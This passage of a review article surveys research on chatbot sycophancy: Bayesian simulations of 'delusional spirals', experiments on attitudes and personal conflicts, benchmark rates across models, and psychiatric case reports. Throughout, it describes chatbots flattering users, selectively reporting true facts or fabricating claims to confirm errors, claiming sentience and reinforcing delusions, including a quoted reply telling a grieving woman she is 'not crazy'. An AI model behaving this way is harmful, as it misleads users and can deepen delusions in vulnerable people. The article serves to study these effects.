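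Batista and Griffiths did not preregister the comparison between the default chatbot and random sequences, but the difference is far too large to be luck. The planned comparisons of discovery rates gave weaker results. The difference between sequences that fitted the guess and sequences that broke it was not significant. The default chatbot did worse than the one that broke guesses, but this difference was significant only in a one-sided test (p = .043). They also report that the default chatbot was statistically equivalent to the one told to fit the guess, but for discovery their test allowed a difference of up to 11.9 percentage points, twice the default group's success rate.

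In the random group, 16.1% of people dropped out without giving a final rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose sequences fitted their guess, possibly because random sequences were more frustrating. Dropouts can't account for the main result, because even if all of them had failed to find the rule, about 25% of the random group would still have found it.

A fifth group used a chatbot that was instructed to praise participants and make them feel intelligent, but not how to choose sequences. In this group, 11.8% found the rule, more than with the default chatbot. Flattering language therefore doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, and the results fit the theory's emphasis on examples.

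The experiment doesn't show that people would have done better without a chatbot, because every group used one. People who attempt Wason's puzzle alone also tend to test sequences that fit their guess, so the default chatbot is best seen as giving them more of the confirming examples they already rely on too much. Random examples of the truth are also a demanding standard, since hardly anyone has access to a random sample of the facts about vinegar or vaccines. Even a search engine returns results that fit the words the user typed.

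### A conversation in four steps

Batista and Griffiths assume that the chatbot draws examples as if the user's guess were true. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) instead model a chatbot that picks the most agreeable statement it could make. They simulate a user who is unsure whether vaccines are safe. Vaccines are safe in the simulation, but neither the user nor the chatbot knows this. Each round of conversation has four steps.

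1. The user states a view, chosen at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she states that view 70% of the time and the opposite view otherwise.
2. The chatbot looks at two new pieces of evidence, such as a study of vaccines and autism and a report of how a child reacted to a flu shot.
3. The chatbot reports one of them. An impartial chatbot picks at random and reports truthfully. A sycophantic one makes whichever claim most strengthens the view that the user has just stated, whether or not the claim is true.
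4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Each piece of evidence points to the truth with probability 3/5 and to the false view with probability 2/5. If the false view were correct, these probabilities would be reversed. A reported item in favour of the false view therefore multiplies the odds on it by 3/5 ÷ 2/5 = 1.5, and an item against it divides them by 1.5. The user starts at even odds. After *n* more items for the false view than against it, her odds are

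$$1.5^{\,n} \text{ to } 1$$

With *n* = 11, the odds are 86 to 1, a probability of 98.9%. With *n* = 12, they are 130 to 1, or 99.2%. A surplus of 12 weak items is enough to make an undecided person 99% sure. The gardener who starts at 20% would need a surplus of 15 to be that sure.

The model also gives a precise meaning to the term delusional spiral. Chandra and colleagues define it as a conversation in which the user's belief in the false view rises over time. They call the spiral catastrophic if

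$$p_t(\text{false view}) \geq 1 - \varepsilon \quad \text{for some round } t < T$$

where $p_t$ is the user's belief before round *t*, *T* is the length of the conversation and ε is the small remaining doubt. In the simulations, *T* is 100 and ε is 1%. The 99% threshold stands for the point at which someone might act on the belief, for instance by cancelling a vaccination. The definition counts everyone who ever reaches 99%, including anyone who later changes her mind, and it contains nothing about distress or resistance to correction. It is therefore a much broader category than clinical delusion.

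Chandra and colleagues varied how often the chatbot gave a sycophantic reply, from never to always in steps of 10 percentage points, and simulated 10,000 conversations at each step. When the chatbot was always impartial, very few users reached 99% confidence in the false view. Under the model's assumptions, at most about 0.8% would do so, even in an endless conversation. When the chatbot was always sycophantic and could make things up, half of the users reached that level of confidence in the false view. The chatbot's claims then depended only on what the user had said, so each user became certain of one view or the other largely because of the opinions she had happened to voice early on.

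Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in only 10% of its replies produced significantly more catastrophic spirals than an impartial one. The team also simulated a chatbot that made random claims, regardless of what the user had said, to separate the effect of agreement from that of falsehood. Random claims misled some users too, but at every rate above zero they misled fewer than sycophantic claims did. Both kinds of error push the user towards the false view, but a sycophantic one also makes her more likely to state that view in the next round, which then brings another reply in its favour.

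### How a truthful chatbot can still mislead

Chandra and colleagues simulated one obvious remedy, which is to stop the chatbot from making things up. Their sycophantic chatbot could report only true items, much like a system that retrieves documents and cites them, but it could still choose which of its two items to report.

Each item has a 40% chance of favouring the false view, so the chance that neither does is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. In the other 64% of rounds, the chatbot has at least one true item that supports the user's mistake. If the user states the true view instead, the chatbot has at least one supporting item in 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84% of rounds.

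| Chatbot | Replies that support the user when she states the true view | Replies that support the user when she states the false view |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 60% | 40% |
| Always sycophantic, but truthful | 84% | 64% |
| Always sycophantic, free to fabricate | 100% | 100% |

At the start, when the user is equally likely to state either view, the truthful sycophant does no more harm than an impartial chatbot. Its replies favour the false view 64% of the time when she states that view and 16% of the time when she states the true one, which averages to 40%. The two chatbots differ once she leans towards either view. The sycophant's replies still move her towards the truth on average as long as she puts less than about 71% on the false view. Above that, they move her away from it. She can pass this threshold by chance, because if early items favouring the false view outnumber those favouring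 the true one by three, she puts 77% on the false view.

If we treat the conversation as a random walk with these probabilities, about 15% of users would eventually reach 99% confidence in the false view, compared with 50% for the fabricating chatbot. That is still around 20 times the rate for an impartial one. In the simulations, truthfulness also made catastrophic spirals less common but did not eliminate them, and the rate was significantly above the impartial baseline even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic.

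Retrieval and accurate citations are therefore useful, but they don't solve this problem. The truthful sycophant would get a perfect score on an audit of claim fidelity. To detect its selective use of facts, an auditor would have to ask about the same subject from opposite points of view and compare which facts each answer includes.

### What forewarning changes

The other remedy Chandra and colleagues tested is to warn the user. Their forewarned user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and exactly how it chooses its replies, but she doesn't know how often it is sycophantic. She starts by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After each reply, she updates her beliefs about vaccines and about the chatbot.

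Forewarning users helped a great deal. The marketing trade publication PPC Land points out that the chart of results for unaware users runs up to 60%, while the one for forewarned users goes only to 1.5%. With the fabricating chatbot, forewarned users still had a significantly higher rate of catastrophic spirals than the impartial baseline when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. The rate declined when 60% or more were sycophantic, because users soon recognize sycophancy in a chatbot that agrees almost every time.

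When the forewarned user concludes that a chatbot is mostly sycophantic, she discounts what it tells her, and her belief stays close to 50%. She avoids the false belief but doesn't learn the true one either, because the warning doesn't give her the evidence that the chatbot left out.

Warning the user that a chatbot may flatter her is not enough, because when it keeps supporting her view, she may simply be right. A chatbot that fabricates is the easier kind to catch. If her view were true, an impartial chatbot would support her in 60% of replies, so it would give ten supporting replies in a row only about 0.6% of the time, while a sycophant that fabricates would do so every time.

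The truthful sycophant is much harder to detect. It supports a mistaken user in 64% of replies, close to the 60% she would expect if she were right and the chatbot impartial. Over 100 replies, a difference of four could easily be chance. She could expose the sycophancy by arguing the other side, since an impartial chatbot would back a false view only 40% of the time, while the sycophant would back either view far more often. But in the model, she voices the opposite view less often as she grows more confident. At 99% confidence, when this test would help most, she does so only about once in 100 rounds.

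In the simulations, combining the two remedies led to fewer catastrophic spirals than truthfulness alone. But when at least 20% of replies were sycophantic, these spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. The truthful chatbot also misled forewarned users more effectively than the fabricating one did. Chandra and colleagues again attribute this to its sycophancy being harder to detect.

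These results are less alarming than the claim that even forewarned ideal reasoners are vulnerable. A user who understands the chatbot's strategy is well calibrated, which limits how often it can fool her. Suppose she starts at even odds. If the view is false, her odds on it must still average 1 to 1 across the sycophancy rates she considers possible. That average would be higher if more than one conversation in 99 took her to odds of 99 to 1, so the overall rate of such conversations can't exceed about 1%, although it can be higher for some chatbots if it is lower for others. With 10,000 simulated conversations per setting, even a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point can be statistically significant.

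Chandra and colleagues reply that small rates matter because 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. That is a fair point about chatbots in general, but the simulated rates can't be multiplied by the number of real users, because they apply to people who begin undecided, discuss one question for up to 100 rounds and get all their evidence from the chatbot.

### How far the assumptions hold

Chandra and colleagues chose plausible values for their numbers rather than estimating them from data. They report that other settings change the overall rates but not the pattern. The rate of sycophancy matters most. For the truthful chatbot, the calculation above implies that a user convinced of the false view will drift back towards the truth if fewer than about 42% of replies are sycophantic. Above that rate, she tends to stay convinced.

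Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate the sycophancy rate of leading models at 50% to 70%, based on a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues. Batista and Griffiths report that the same study found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases, but that models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%. Such tests measure whether a model gives in when a user disagrees, not which facts it selects. Real chatbots could therefore be above or below the 42% line, and newer ones may differ from those tested in 2025.

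The two-hypothesis set-up leaves out answers such as "safe for most people, with these exceptions". With only two options, any evidence against one view supports the other, which makes certainty easier to reach. A person who could choose a middle position might settle on it. But more options also give a chatbot more ways to accommodate a user, and the argument by Batista and Griffiths works for any number of hypotheses.

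Each round of the simulation also provides two new, independent facts. On most subjects, a chatbot would run out of new evidence long before the hundredth reply and start to repeat or reword what it had already said. A perfectly rational user would give the repetitions no weight, so the simulation probably overstates how far she could be misled. A real user may well count them again, like the gardener who treats a second yes from the same chatbot as independent confirmation.

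The assumption that the user never looks elsewhere matters more. In the model, each reply from an always sycophantic but truthful chatbot moves a convinced user an average of 0.28 items further towards the false view, and each independent piece of evidence moves her 0.20 items back. Three pieces of evidence for every two replies would be enough to reverse her drift on average. This works only if she neither picks sources because they agree with her nor asks the chatbot to interpret them.

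Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, reach a similar conclusion with equations from physics. In their model, a user's belief tends to return to a resting point, while the chatbot's echo pushes it away. The push equals the degree of echoing multiplied by the user's fondness for flattery. If the push is below a threshold, the user's own judgement brings the belief back. Above the threshold, the belief settles at one of two extremes and is hard to dislodge. Strong, authentic information can still bring it back, but information that the chatbot has picked to suit the user adds to the push. Ghosh and colleagues did not measure these quantities in people, so the model shows that escape is possible but not how much evidence a real person would need.

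Some evidence suggests that the feedback loop exists outside simulations. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed the chat logs of 19 people with delusional beliefs. They found that a model in which the user and the chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot. The 19 people came from a support group and through media contacts, so they are not typical users.

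The number game has the opposite limitation. It tested real people, but on a subject that mattered little to them, in sessions that typically lasted about five minutes and paid $1.10. People have no long-held opinions about number rules, so they may change their minds more readily than they would about politics or their health. They also have little reason to think hard. Batista and Griffiths accept that the effect could be weaker or stronger for beliefs that matter to people. The puzzle was also well suited to producing the effect, because the obvious guesses are narrower than the true rule. Batista and Griffiths cite earlier research suggesting that looking for examples that fit one's guess is misleading mainly in this situation, and can otherwise be a sensible strategy.

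People who pay little attention to a chatbot are harder to mislead than the unaware user simulated by Chandra and colleagues, even though they reason worse. The simulated user calculates perfectly but trusts the chatbot completely, so she gives every reply its full weight. Real people are often less responsive, as when participants in Wu and colleagues' experiment left their ratings unchanged. The unaware user therefore isn't quite an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot, which is how Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal reasoner.

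People may also learn to expect flattery. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) proposes a model in which users discount the level of agreement they are used to, so sycophancy distorts their choices only when it exceeds that level or when they are naive about it. In the paper's experiment, talking to a sycophantic chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together. This is compatible with the simulations of forewarned users, most of whom were not misled either. In both models, the people at greatest risk are those who mistake a chatbot's agreement for independent evidence.

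## What experiments with agreeable chatbots have found

Experiments show that a chatbot instructed to agree with people can make them surer of their views and less willing to admit fault. Ordinary chatbots also tend to side with users, but their effects have been weaker, and in one large study they improved people's decisions. The results are hard to compare because researchers use the word "sycophancy" for different behaviours. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) distinguish four behaviours that earlier studies have measured.

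| Behaviour | How the gardener might meet it |
|---|---|
| Agreeing with an error | She insists that vinegar kills roots, and the chatbot drops its correct answer. |
| Endorsing conduct | She sprayed her neighbour's flower bed without asking, and the chatbot tells her she did nothing wrong. |
| Supporting a political view | She wants a ban on herbicides, and the chatbot gives only arguments for one. |
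| Accepting a premise | She asks how often to spray so that the weeds never return, and the chatbot answers without questioning whether spraying can achieve that. |

Changing a chatbot's instructions can affect some of these behaviours and not others. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) instructed OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to be either mildly or strongly sycophantic. Both versions validated the user in 94.3% of responses, but the strong version more often accepted the user's framing (71.6% against 58.8%) and more often told both sides of the same dispute they were not at fault when each asked separately (62.7% against 40.7%).

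### How sycophantic current models are

Conlon and Schwardmann made the widest comparison of recent models. They wrote two opening messages for each of 30 decisions, such as how much money to give to a stranger. In one, the user leaned towards giving a lot, and in the other, towards giving little. A language model then counted the arguments for and against the user's leaning in each reply. Because every decision appeared with both leanings, an impartial chatbot should average about 50% supporting arguments.

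All 102 models that Conlon and Schwardmann compared, from 17 companies, gave more supporting than opposing arguments. They included models behind the leading products of September 2026, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. On a scale where 50% is balanced, the two models in their experiment averaged 64.3%, and nearly three quarters of the others scored lower. Scores have shown no significant trend since 2024. These figures may understate the slant, because about 27% of the results came from replies with no argument on either side, which they scored as 50%.

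Other tests show a stronger tendency to agree with users. Without special instructions, GPT-5.4-mini agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on three sets of questions for which 50% would be neutral. Naveed and Fain also had a simulated user repeatedly press the model to change its answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. By the end, 59.6% of its answers were correct, compared with 81.9% when they told it to put accuracy before agreement.

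Older rates of chatbot sycophancy are still widely quoted. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 earlier models, including GPT-4o, on 2,000 Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models affirmed the poster's conduct in 51% of cases on average. The human rate was 0% only because the team had selected posts with that verdict, and some individual readers would surely have sided with the poster. The 58% rate from Fanous and colleagues is just as dated and, as Iyer (2025) explains in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, includes cases in which the user was right and the chatbot should have changed its answer.

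### More extreme political views

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes their designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The chatbot validated one group's views on gun control, questioned a second group's, and had no special instructions for a third. A control group talked to it about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and added abortion, immigration and universal healthcare as topics.

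Iyer reports that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The questioning chatbot left attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, so the experiment is better evidence of the effects a deliberately sycophantic chatbot can have than of the ordinary product's effects.

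These shifts are small, and they don't prove overconfidence, because gun control has no agreed correct answer to check people's certainty against. A better sign of overconfidence is that people who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy, though a brief conversation about politics gave them hardly any evidence for higher ratings.

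The third experiment, with 1,183 people, separated the effect of facts from the effect of validation. People who had talked to the agreeable chatbot ended with more extreme attitudes than people who had talked to the disagreeable one, but only when the chatbots supplied facts. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. The finding about facts fits the Bayesian models in which a chatbot misleads by selecting true statements.

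*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) found a similar order of importance in an experiment on ranked-choice voting, a less familiar subject. The experiment varied both the slant of the information and how sycophantic the tone was. Slanted information had a strong effect on attitudes, and sycophancy had a smaller but significant one. Sycophancy may therefore affect attitudes on its own, at least where people don't already have firm opinions.

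### Feeling in the right

Cheng and colleagues studied personal conflicts in three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong but GPT-4o had not. They then read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight exchanges. The table shows the difference in ratings between people who received the sycophantic version and those who received the critical one, in points on scales from 1 to 7.

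| | Imagined conflicts | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 and +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 and −1.03 | −0.49 |

The margins of error in the live-chat experiment imply effects of roughly 0.6 standard deviations on participants' feeling of being in the right and 0.25 on their willingness to repair the relationship, which meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing their own behaviour. When participants wrote a message to the other person, 50% of the sycophantic group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the other group.

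People also trusted the agreeable chatbot more, rating its competence 0.43 points higher and its integrity 0.45 points higher in the live chats. But more trust did not always make advice more influential. In one of the imagined-conflict experiments, the team told half the participants that a person had written the reply and the other half that an AI system had. People trusted the supposed human more, yet the same advice influenced both groups about equally.

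No group talked to a neutral chatbot or went without one, so the gap of 1.04 points is between people whose chatbot took their side and people whose chatbot criticised them. Some of that gap may come from criticism lowering people's confidence. A crowd had judged the person to be wrong in the imagined disputes, but nobody had established who was at fault in the live chats, so some people there who felt more in the right may well have been right.

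Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version partly because participants often read neutral replies as approval. Ibrahim and colleagues included one in a follow-up experiment with 1,099 people. After a single conversation, people who used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who used the neutral one. The two teams measured different outcomes, so this doesn't overturn the earlier result, but it suggests that agreement alone may have a smaller effect than the difference between agreement and criticism.

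### When confidence did not differ

In their November 2026 study, Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics with a chatbot. Each person talked to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: objective, default, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. People's confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and the rise did not differ significantly between versions (p = 0.298). The share of discussions in which people changed their opinion rating did not differ significantly either.

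People did notice the difference in style. They rated the objective version 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47, although the objective version had been instructed to stay respectful.

The objective version may also have made some people less sure. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with it (about 20) and 3.6% of those with the default version (about 5). That difference was statistically significant, but the test across all four versions narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.056). Confidence also fell in 9.7% of discussions with the strongly sycophantic version, so losses of confidence did not consistently become less common as agreement increased.

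| | Rathje and colleagues, first experiment | Cheng and colleagues, live chats | Naveed and Fain, opinion study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Gun control | A conflict from the person's own life | Three milder policy questions |
| Main comparison | A conversation about pets | A critical chatbot | Objective and default chatbots |
| Length | A short conversation | 8 exchanges | 3.4 exchanges per topic on average |
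| People per group | About 270 | About 400 | About 50 |

Statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size, probably explains part of the disagreement. A study with 50 people per group would usually detect an effect of 0.6 standard deviations, like the one on feeling in the right, but would miss an effect of 0.25, like the one on willingness to repair, about three times in four. Having each person discuss three topics adds some precision, but the study could still easily have missed a modest effect on confidence.

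Everyone in the opinion study discussed the topic with a chatbot, so there was no control conversation like the one about pets. The study therefore could not show whether all four versions made people surer than they would otherwise have been. The result is evidence that the styles had similar effects, but only weak evidence that they had none.

The short length of the conversations is a less convincing explanation, because those in the gun control experiment were short too. Too small a difference in sycophancy probably isn't the reason either, since the objective version agreed with users 54.8% of the time on one set of test questions and the strongly sycophantic version 89.5%. The subject could matter, since people may defend their conduct or their views on guns more readily than their views on plastic bags. To find out, researchers would need to test the same chatbots on both kinds of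 subject with several hundred people in each group.

### Decisions that moved closer together

The most favourable evidence comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's March 2026 experiment, which had 1,510 participants. Each person faced ten of 30 decisions, such as splitting money with a stranger, investing in a fund or working out a tax bill. They first indicated which way they were leaning. For some decisions, they then talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before choosing, and for others they went straight to their final choice. Conlon and Schwardmann could compare an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot, which was not possible in the live-chat study of personal conflicts or in Batista and Griffiths' number-rule experiment.

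Without a chatbot, the choices of people with opposite leanings were about one standard deviation apart. The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, and 62% of its arguments supported the user's leaning, yet conversations with it narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82.3% had expected the gap to widen.

People's views can also converge because they adopt the same mistake, so convergence alone does not show that their judgement improved. But on questions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved people's accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, probably because even slanted replies contained facts and counterarguments that some users had not considered. People also became more confident, both on these questions and on matters of preference, where nobody can check whether the extra confidence was justified.

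In a third condition, researchers instructed the chatbot to help people feel confident in their leaning, and the share of supporting arguments rose to 77%. This extra sycophancy removed most of the chatbot's benefit. The gap between the two groups was about the same as without a chatbot, and not significantly wider.

This result is broadly consistent with the political experiments. In both, an ordinary chatbot did not significantly strengthen people's initial positions, and the harm appeared when researchers instructed the chatbot to agree more. The main difference is that the deliberately sycophantic chatbot made political attitudes more extreme, but only cancelled the benefit in the decision experiment. This may be because people had more to learn about tax bills than about gun control. However, the ordinary chatbot's effect did not differ significantly between moral and other decisions,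 or between questions with and without a correct answer, so the type of task is unlikely to fully explain the difference. Few of the decisions involved people's identity or relationships, where Conlon and Schwardmann think sycophancy could do more harm.

### Three weeks of agreeable advice

The May 2026 studies by Ibrahim and colleagues examined whether sycophantic chatbots change how people experience conversations with other people. In one study, 592 people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them (0.18 standard deviations). They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about the situation enough (0.26 standard deviations). If that feeling keeps them from discussing it with someone else, they lose a chance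 to hear an objection and discover a mistake.

The longest study followed 1,364 US adults for three weeks. Three groups had 12 conversations with a version of GPT-4o that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging, and a fourth group had none. All three versions had the same instructions on tone, so comparing the sycophantic version with the neutral one comes closer to separating the effect of agreement from that of friendliness.

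By the end of the study, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others. The difference in satisfaction is small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure rather than one of the study's main outcomes. The researchers had also chosen topics on which uncritical support could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so a typical mix of conversations might have had less effect.

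The experiment found few direct signs of epistemic harm. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one had no detectable effect on intellectual humility or on people's certainty about their perspective after a conversation. Certainty did not build up over the three weeks either. These results are reassuring about everyday advice, but the design gave false beliefs little opportunity to grow, because the chatbot kept no memory of earlier sessions and participants chose among 16 topics instead of pursuing one idea for weeks.

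### When ratings reward agreement

A company that relies on user ratings will tend to choose a chatbot that misleads users if they prefer it. The objective version of GPT-5.4-mini kept far more of its answers correct under pressure than the default version, but people who discussed policy with it rated their satisfaction at 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the default. Training on users' approval can then make the chosen chatbot more misleading, and a competitor whose chatbot offers more criticism risks losing customers.

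Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described sycophantic chatbots as "objective" or "fair", and those in the political experiments saw such chatbots as unbiased. People who mistake agreement for impartial advice will also reward it for seeming impartial, even if they don't enjoy being misled.

Several teams have found that people prefer agreement to criticism, and because they used different subjects and measures, the evidence for this is fairly strong. There is much weaker evidence that people want more agreement than ordinary chatbots already provide.

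| Study | Choice or comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chats | Sycophantic or critical | Likelihood of returning to the sycophantic one was 0.61 points higher on a seven-point scale |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people | Sycophantic, neutral or challenging | 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one |
| Naveed and Fain, opinion study | Strongly sycophantic or default | No significant difference in respect, trust or satisfaction |
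| Conlon and Schwardmann | More sycophantic or default | People were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the more sycophantic one again (p < 0.10) |

The last two results suggest that approval levels off, and may even fall slightly, once a chatbot is about as agreeable as the usual products. This would fit the absence of a trend across the 102 models. Companies may already have found roughly the level that users like, in which case the incentive to please users is more likely to keep sycophancy where it is than to increase it. That would be a smaller problem than steadily rising sycophancy, but it would still discourage companies from making their chatbots more critical.

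It is also unclear what people are rewarding. Naveed and Fain did not vary tone separately from agreement, so the low ratings for the objective version may reflect how it expressed disagreement. They also measured its accuracy and popularity on different tasks, so no user had to choose between a correct answer and a pleasant one. In the study with three chatbots, which kept the instructions on tone constant, people who chose the sycophantic one mostly said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

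Most of these preferences come from people who had used a chatbot for a few minutes and lost nothing if its advice was bad. Many of the measures are stated intentions. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants' choice of chatbot determined which one they would talk to next, but only for a randomly selected 1% of them. A gardener who enjoys being told she is right to use vinegar on weeds may rate the chatbot differently when the weeds have grown back six weeks later.

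## From overconfidence to delusion in long conversations

After weeks of talking to a chatbot, some people have become convinced that they could speak to the dead or shield Europe from American tariffs. These beliefs are far more extreme than any in the experiments on agreeable chatbots, and psychiatrists disagree about how much chatbots contributed to them.

### What psychiatrists mean by a delusion

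The DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, accept this only as a rough guide, because it doesn't clearly separate delusions from superstition, religious belief or conspiracy theories. Psychosis is a broader loss of contact with reality that can include delusions, hallucinations and disorganised thought. Nielsen and Osler describe it as an estrangement from the world shared with others, in which a person can no longer see how strange their own view is.

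A gardener who keeps spraying vinegar after it has failed three times is merely stubborn. If she becomes convinced that the surviving weeds spell out instructions meant only for her, and stops going to work so she can decipher them, a psychiatrist would suspect psychosis.

"AI psychosis" is a media label, not a diagnosis, as the psychiatrist John Torous explains in Harvard's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026). Nielsen and Osler object that it groups together very different conditions. One published definition covers any psychiatric symptom that worsens after intense chatbot use, which would include an anxious person who sleeps worse but has not lost touch with reality. Delusions about AI don't form a natural group either. People with schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease may all believe that their neighbours are spying on them, yet they need different treatment.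 The same could be true of people who believe that a chatbot is a god. Nielsen and Osler also worry that the label will shame people into hiding their chatbot use from doctors and relatives, though they accept that it puts useful pressure on AI companies.

### Two patients with no earlier psychosis

*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties who began using ChatGPT intensely while writing his master's thesis. He then asked it for advice on self-development and later discussed deeply personal matters with it. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy. He became convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market, which would protect Europe from the tariffs the United States imposed in April 2025. ChatGPT's replies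 consistently supported these beliefs, and he contacted several politicians about them.

As his behaviour became more erratic, he voluntarily entered a psychiatric ward, where doctors gave him sedatives against his will. The mania and delusions gradually faded after he left. Seven months later he had no symptoms and was working full-time. Neither he nor his family had a history of mental illness, and the doctors found no drug use or physical disease. Østergaard concludes that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. However, mania often first appears in early adulthood, and someone who is becoming manic may talk to a chatbot for hours because of the illness.

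*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) reports the case of a 26-year-old woman, also with no earlier psychosis or mania, who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* (López González) reports that her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier. She was short of sleep and hoped that the chatbot could digitally resurrect him. "You're not crazy," it replied. "You're at the edge of something." She had worked on language models herself, so knowing how they work evidently did not protect her. But lack of sleep can also contribute to psychosis, so it is hard to tell how much of a part the replies played.

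### What the long chat logs contain

Case reports summarize weeks of conversation in a few lines, but *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. These are apparently the same people whose logs Mehta and colleagues modelled. Some of the logs came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit community for people emotionally harmed by AI. The team excluded logs without signs of delusion, so its percentages describe severe cases and can't be applied to ordinary users.

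Chatbots often repeated the user's idea in grander terms. When one user discussed whether an AI's inability to feel stillness might keep it from being sentient, the chatbot called this "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy". In another reply, a chatbot described a user's idea as "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". The user could then start from the inflated version in the next message. Chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of users' messages. Nine of the 19 logs involved invented scientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel.

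These beliefs spanned many conversations rather than depending on a single long one. The median conversation had only 14 messages, but people averaged about 250 conversations and 20,600 messages each. Some developed rituals to carry "their" chatbot from one conversation to the next. One user pasted the same description of its personality into several conversations, and the chatbot then claimed that the description had caused "emergent behavior". Starting a new conversation didn't give this user an independent opinion, because the pasted description carried over the old premise.

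The percentages are approximate because a Gemini model labelled the messages. In a sample of 560, its labels matched the majority of human reviewers 77.9% of the time. It flagged 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts, and the reviewers confirmed 82 of them. Most of the conversations involved GPT-4o, and 11.8% involved GPT-5, so the logs are weak evidence about the chatbots of late 2026.

### A loop between user and chatbot

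*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) explains such conversations as a feedback loop. Suppose a man suspects that his colleagues left him out of lunch on purpose. He mentions this to a chatbot that tends to agree with users because it was trained on human ratings that favor agreement. It replies that his suspicion is understandable. Confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to information that fits one's existing beliefs, leads him to treat this reply as stronger evidence than it is. He returns with more incidents and a firmer tone. The chatbot adapts to the conversation so far, so its replies begin to fit the story of a man whose colleagues are plotting against him.

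Two other factors strengthen the loop. If he comes to see the chatbot as a companion who understands him, he may stop questioning its answers. He may also spend less time with people, especially if he is socially anxious, because a chatbot never rejects him and makes no demands. He then loses the friend who might have told him that the lunch was a last-minute plan. Here the user and the chatbot have different biases that reinforce each other, whereas in the Bayesian simulation of spirals the user reasoned perfectly and only the chatbot was biased.

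*Folie à deux* is a condition in which one person's delusion passes to someone close to them. Nielsen and Osler consider the term misleading when applied to chatbots, since a chatbot has no psychosis to pass on. Dohnány and colleagues use it to describe mutual reinforcement between user and chatbot, and do not claim that chatbots hold beliefs.

They tested the idea in 300 simulated conversations, all of which began with the suspicion about lunch. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia. Another played a chatbot with one of six styles, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. A third copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. The team then examined whether each side's rating predicted the other's next one, with a model of roughly this form:

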